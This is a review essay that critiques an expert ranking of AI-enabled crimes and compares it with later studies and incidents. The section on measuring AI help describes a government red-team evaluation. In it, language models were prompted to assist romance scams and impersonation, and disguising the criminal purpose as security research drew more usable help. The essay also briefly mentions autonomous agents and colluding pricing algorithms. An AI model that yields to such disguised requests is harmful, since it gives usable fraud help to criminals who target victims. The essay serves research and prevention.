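"AI-enabled future crime" also plots the crimes on a chart, with harm on the horizontal axis and difficulty of defeat on the vertical. Most of the crimes of highest concern are in the upper right, meaning they are very harmful and hard to stop. Crimes in the lower left do relatively little damage and are easy to stop.

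The authors suggest that the lower right of the chart is the most promising place to spend money, since crimes there are very harmful but relatively easy to defeat. Going by their descriptions, driverless vehicles and attack drones would belong there. The chart therefore leads to different priorities from the ranking, where a crime scores lower if it is easy to stop.

The chart omits achievability, so a crime could look like a good target for spending even if nobody can commit it. The horizontal axis is also ambiguous. It represents harm according to the text, but "the harmfulness or profitability of the crime" according to the caption. The difference would matter for large-scale blackmail, which scored high on profit but only average on harm.

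### What readers can't check

The interquartile ranges, shown as error bars on the chart, are the only published measure of agreement between the groups. With six groups, these ranges may not reflect one group's strong disagreement. If four groups rate a crime +1, one rates it +3 and one rates it −3, the interquartile range is zero.

The paper also doesn't describe a margin of error for the combined score, although taking the minimum of two estimates can make the score too low on average. Suppose a crime's true sums are both 1.0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low, independently. The combined score is 1.5 if both estimates are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0.5 otherwise. Its average is therefore 0.75, when the true score is 1.0. A crime like market bombing, with one sum far below the other, would not lose points this way. These errors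 therefore tend to lower the scores of crimes that are equally strong on likelihood and impact, which are the crimes the formula is supposed to find.

The authors did not publish the groups' ratings, and the paper's data availability statement reads "Not applicable". With the ratings, anyone could test how much these choices matter by changing the weights, undoing the mergers or leaving out one group at a time. Six groups rating 20 crimes on four dimensions would have produced at most 480 numbers after merging, which would fit on one page.

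## Do other methods and later events bear the ranking out?

Nobody can rerun the ranking without the groups' ratings, but it can be tested against later assessments of future crimes by Dawes Centre researchers, who used different methods, and against almost eight years of events since the workshop.

### Two later studies from the Dawes Centre

In June 2019, four months after the AI workshop, the Centre held a sandpit on cryptocurrency crime, which Trozze, Kamps and colleagues (2022) describe in *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime*. The 27 participants included police, academics and staff of banks and technology companies. They used nearly the same four dimensions as the AI delegates, but each person gave their own ratings and said how certain they were.

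The Centre's later study was about the metaverse, a planned network of shared virtual worlds that people would enter as avatars. Gómez-Quintero, Johnson and colleagues (2024) asked two panels to rate 30 possible crimes in *A scoping study of crime facilitated by the metaverse*. One panel was a mixed group, mostly from the UK and mainland Europe, and the other consisted almost entirely of police officers from 16 countries.

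| | AI workshop | Trozze and colleagues | Gómez-Quintero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rated | Six groups (31 people) | 27 individuals | Panels of 27 and 31 individuals |
| Source of the crimes | Organisers' undocumented review, plus groups' ideas | Participants' ideas, after a briefing on a documented search | Documented search (22 crimes), plus experts' ideas (8) |
| Crimes rated | 18 or 20 | 5 | 30 |
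| Scale | Grid from −3 to +3 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |
| Dimensions | Harm, profit, achievability, defeatability | Harm, profit, feasibility, defeatability | Harm, frequency, achievability, defeatability |
| Certainty rating | No | Yes | Yes |

In both later studies, a high defeatability score means that a crime is easy to stop, the opposite of its meaning in the AI study.

Trozze and colleagues documented their searches, so they could compare experts' fears with the published research. Ransomware and fake cryptocurrency wallets worried the participants but had received only modest attention in the literature, while phishing had received more than its perceived risk seemed to justify. The AI study doesn't allow this comparison because its authors didn't count their examples.

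Free rating scales also keep information that a forced grid loses. The cryptocurrency participants generally thought the frauds were easier to commit than to stop, but the standardised AI ratings can't show whether the delegates thought the same about AI crime.

The participants rated pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders inflate a coin's price and then sell, among the most profitable and feasible crimes but also among the least harmful. The AI study's formula would have hidden this contrast by adding the profit and harm ratings together.

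The cryptocurrency sandpit had weaknesses too. Participants could see the anonymised results as they came in, which may have influenced later votes. One of the two invited talks was about pump-and-dump schemes, which may partly explain why participants felt so certain about them.

Gómez-Quintero and colleagues took more care to collect independent views. Participants silently wrote down possible crimes for ten minutes before discussing them, and later rated every crime anonymously. The researchers weighted each rating by the participant's confidence in it. If one person rates a crime's harm at 9 with a confidence of 8, and another rates it at 4 with a confidence of 2, the weighted mean is (9 × 8 + 4 × 2)/10 = 8, compared with an ordinary mean of 6.5. The researchers acknowledge doubts in earlier work about whether confident experts are more accurate, but found that the weighting did not distort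 their results.

They then multiplied harm by frequency to get a risk score. The two panels' risk scores agreed strongly, with a correlation of 0.80, but the police panel was more worried about money laundering, scoring it 60 out of 100 compared with the mixed panel's 46. The AI workshop could not have shown this agreement or difference because its groups were mixed. The metaverse panels were not fully independent, though, since the second heard shortened versions of the first panel's briefings and rated the same list.

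Stalking ranked much higher in the metaverse study. It was in the second-lowest level of the AI ranking, but the mixed panel placed it ninth out of 30 and rated its harm at 7.8 out of 10. Rating frequency separately probably helped, because people could rate a crime as very harmful to each victim without considering how many victims it would have. But the metaverse study excluded terrorism and other national threats, so there were fewer serious crimes to rank above stalking.

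Impersonation ranked lower on the metaverse list, which split it into several narrow crimes, such as posing as a doctor or a broker. The mixed panel placed none of them higher than twelfth. This fits the suspicion that "audio and video impersonation" ranked higher in the AI study because the category was so broad, but it doesn't refute the AI ranking, since the technology was different.

### Measuring how much AI models help

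All these ratings are opinions. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, has measured part of achievability directly by asking AI models to help with crimes. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and impersonation of chief executives. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios.

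Each test consisted of 12 prompts that followed a crime from planning and contact with the victim to evading detection and finding more victims. The researchers wrote versions for different offenders, from an amateur working alone to an organised group. Some prompts stated the criminal purpose openly, while others disguised it, for example as research for a security presentation. The 1,674 tests produced 20,088 evaluations.

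Another AI model graded the responses from 1 to 6 on two scales. "Actionability" measured whether a response contained material that a criminal could use, and "information access" whether it went beyond what a web search would provide. On actionability, 1 meant a refusal, 2 generic information and 4 material ready for immediate use. The results were:

- 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 on actionability, and 5.6% scored 4 or more.
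- 67.5% scored 1 or 2 on information access, and 7.5% scored 4 or more.
- Among models that developers had altered to remove their safeguards, 22.5% of responses scored 4 or more on actionability.
- Disguising the purpose raised the predicted actionability score by an average of 0.86 points.

These results suggest that feasibility depends heavily on which model an offender uses. Llama 3.1 8B Uncensored, a small model without safeguards, was the most helpful on actionability, and newer or larger models did not consistently help more. The 2020 study's delegates gave each crime a single achievability rating, which couldn't reflect this difference between models.

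The low scores are only weak evidence that the delegates overrated achievability. The tests covered text alone, so they left out the faked voices and faces behind the top-ranked crime. The researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards, and more capable models have since replaced the ones they tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. The tests also measured how good the help was, not how much labour it saved. In tailored phishing, that saving would matter even to a fraudster who already knows how to write a convincing email.

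The AI Security Institute plans to test more than text. Its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* lists realistic audio and video among the Institute's main concerns, along with AI agents that could commit crimes on a large scale without human oversight.

### What can later events prove?

In *The SUPA mechanisms of crime opportunity evolution*, a Dawes Centre paper from October 2026, Hammocks, Bowers and colleagues distinguish between a crime opportunity and a crime that occurs. An opportunity can exist before anyone exploits it, and offenders may never do so, for example because they lack the resources or never learn of the method. The researchers consider police records better for tracking emerging crimes, and expert exercises better for identifying opportunities further ahead.

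The AI delegates rated opportunities for crime, so a recorded case shows that an opportunity was real, but a lack of cases doesn't show that the delegates were wrong. The period they considered runs to about 2034, and successful prevention would also leave few cases to find. They ranked crimes by concern rather than expected frequency, so a rare crime can deserve a high place. A serious crime that has become established but was never on the list is stronger evidence that the exercise failed.

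Records of AI crime are poor, too. Maras notes in *AI crime* that countries have no standard categories or reporting systems for it, so nobody knows how common it is. Prosecutions and news reports can show that a crime happens, but they miss cases where victims don't report the crime or nobody notices the use of AI. Fraud totals don't separate out the cases that involve AI. For example, the £106 million that Mai and colleagues cite for annual UK losses to romance fraud covers all such fraud, with or without AI.

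### Which of the ranked crimes have happened?

There is good evidence that audio and video impersonation can succeed on a large scale. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* describes a case in which an employee of a company in Hong Kong transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of senior executives. Profit was this crime's lowest score in the ranking, partly because fraud seemed likely to work better against individuals than institutions. The Hong Kong case suggests this judgement was too cautious.

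The evidence on cloned voices is weaker. Maras describes frauds in which victims say they heard a relative screaming or asking for help, but treats the use of AI as suspected, not established. The known cases support ranking impersonation high, but can't show that it belongs first.

Criminals also appear to use AI for tailored phishing. In *AI and Serious Online Crime*, Burton (2025) names phishing as an area where AI-enabled crime is accelerating, although criminals' use of AI is still at an early stage. The report draws on four months of consultation and interviews with government, industry and police, according to Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime*. The report therefore relies partly on expert opinion, as the ranking does.

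Experiments provide more direct evidence that phishing emails written by AI work. Heiding and Lermen tested such emails on older volunteers, and 11% fell for them, according to Mai and colleagues. That figure alone doesn't show how often criminals send these emails, or whether they are more effective than emails written by people.

AI-written propaganda also exists, though its influence is harder to establish. OpenAI has reported banning accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used ChatGPT.

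This is strong evidence that such campaigns exist, because OpenAI can see how people use its own service. But it can't see how they use other companies' models, and its bans don't show how many people a campaign reached or persuaded. The bans therefore can't settle whether the delegates were right to rate the harm of fake news above average.

The case for driverless vehicles as weapons is much weaker, even though they ranked in the second-highest level. Hammocks and colleagues still describe driverless ram-raiding as something that could happen, and say offenders might never try it. Maras doesn't mention any attack with a driverless vehicle, although that article focuses on cybercrime. The delegates' high achievability rating looks premature, but about seven years remain in the period they were considering. An attacker with access to an ordinary car also has little reason to take the extra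 trouble of using a driverless one, at least for a single attack.

Learning-based cyber attacks may have ranked too low. They finished in the middle band because the delegates doubted that criminals could carry them out. According to Maras, criminals now use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and to make malware that adapts to avoid detection. Mai and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the AI company Anthropic on what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

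Some claims about criminals' AI tools should be treated more cautiously. Maras notes that tools sold for cybercrime reportedly had limited abilities in 2023, and that newer ones only "purportedly" overcome those limits. Much of the evidence comes from technology and security companies. Even so, the delegates' main reason for ranking these attacks lower no longer looks convincing.

Forgery, which came last, is difficult to test. Forgery in the AI study mainly meant fake art, and Maras's overview of AI crime doesn't mention it. Mai and colleagues do report that document forgery accounts for 30% of false applications for bank accounts, but the figure doesn't show how many of the forgers used AI. The closest comparison in the metaverse study is counterfeit digital goods, such as fake designer bags for avatars. The mixed panel expected these to be common but gave them the second-lowest harm score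 of all 30 crimes. That score offers some support for forgery's low place, although it is also only opinion.

### The crimes missing from the list

In October 2025, Accelerated Capability Environment's *Keeping police one step ahead of criminals using AI*, a case study of work for the Home Office, listed four types of crime that generative AI was already accelerating: fraud, disinformation, child sexual abuse material and abuse through non-consensual intimate images. The 2020 study ranked forms of fraud and disinformation near the top, but its list of 20 crimes has no heading for either of the other two.

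There is strong evidence that AI-made abuse images are a serious problem. *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* reports that researchers collected 3,512 of them from one dark-web forum and judged 90% realistic enough for the law to treat them like real abuse images. Maras reports that a 2025 operation involving 19 countries led to arrests of people linked to a platform for creating and sharing such material. Offenders also turn innocent photographs of children into explicit fakes and use them for blackmail.

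An EU ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes, began to apply in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*.

The delegates may have discussed some of these acts under other headings. Impersonation included faked video, and large-scale blackmail included fabricated evidence. But neither heading covers making abuse images to trade them, or sharing a fake nude to humiliate a classmate.

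Experts could have foreseen the problem in 2019. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues point out that participants in a 1995 forecasting study by Coutorie had already anticipated computer-generated sexual abuse material. King and colleagues' literature search in 2017 had also found work on AI and sexual offences.

The authors don't explain the gap, so its cause can only be inferred. It seems more likely to come from how they gathered the crimes than from how the delegates ranked them. The delegates' preference for crimes that work at scale could have lowered a crime's rank, as it did for stalking, but stalking was still on the list. The workshop's themes were mostly technologies and techniques, so they didn't prompt the groups to consider sexual offences, and none of the organisations named in the paper represented individual victims.

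The metaverse study supports this explanation. Its literature search also produced no entry for child sexual abuse material, but the experts added one during the workshop. The mixed panel, which included four people from the voluntary sector, then gave it the highest risk score of all 30 crimes. Asking everyone to write down ideas before the discussion may have helped fill the gap.

The preference for scale might still have affected the rating of AI-made sexual images if they had been on the list. A group that focused on the harm to one victim might have ranked them low, as with stalking. But software can produce these images in large numbers, and a group that considered this could have ranked them near the top.

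### Published criticism

Little criticism of the study's method seems to have been published, and there is no sign of a reply from its authors. Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) comes closest, citing the study among works that treat AI as a tool for crime. Campedelli objects that these works are at least four years old and focused on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, rather than on generative AI.

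The description doesn't fit the AI study well. Its top-ranked crime depends on generated audio and video, and its authors discussed the text generator that made the news during the workshop. The point about age is fairer, since the delegates met before chatbots and AI agents were in wide use.

Campedelli argues more broadly that criminologists should also study what AI agents do when they interact with each other. Such agents could break the law without anyone telling them to, and Campedelli cites scandals in which pricing algorithms colluded. All 20 crimes in the ranking involve human offenders. Maras includes crimes by autonomous systems in an overview of AI crime, but describes them as an anticipated development.
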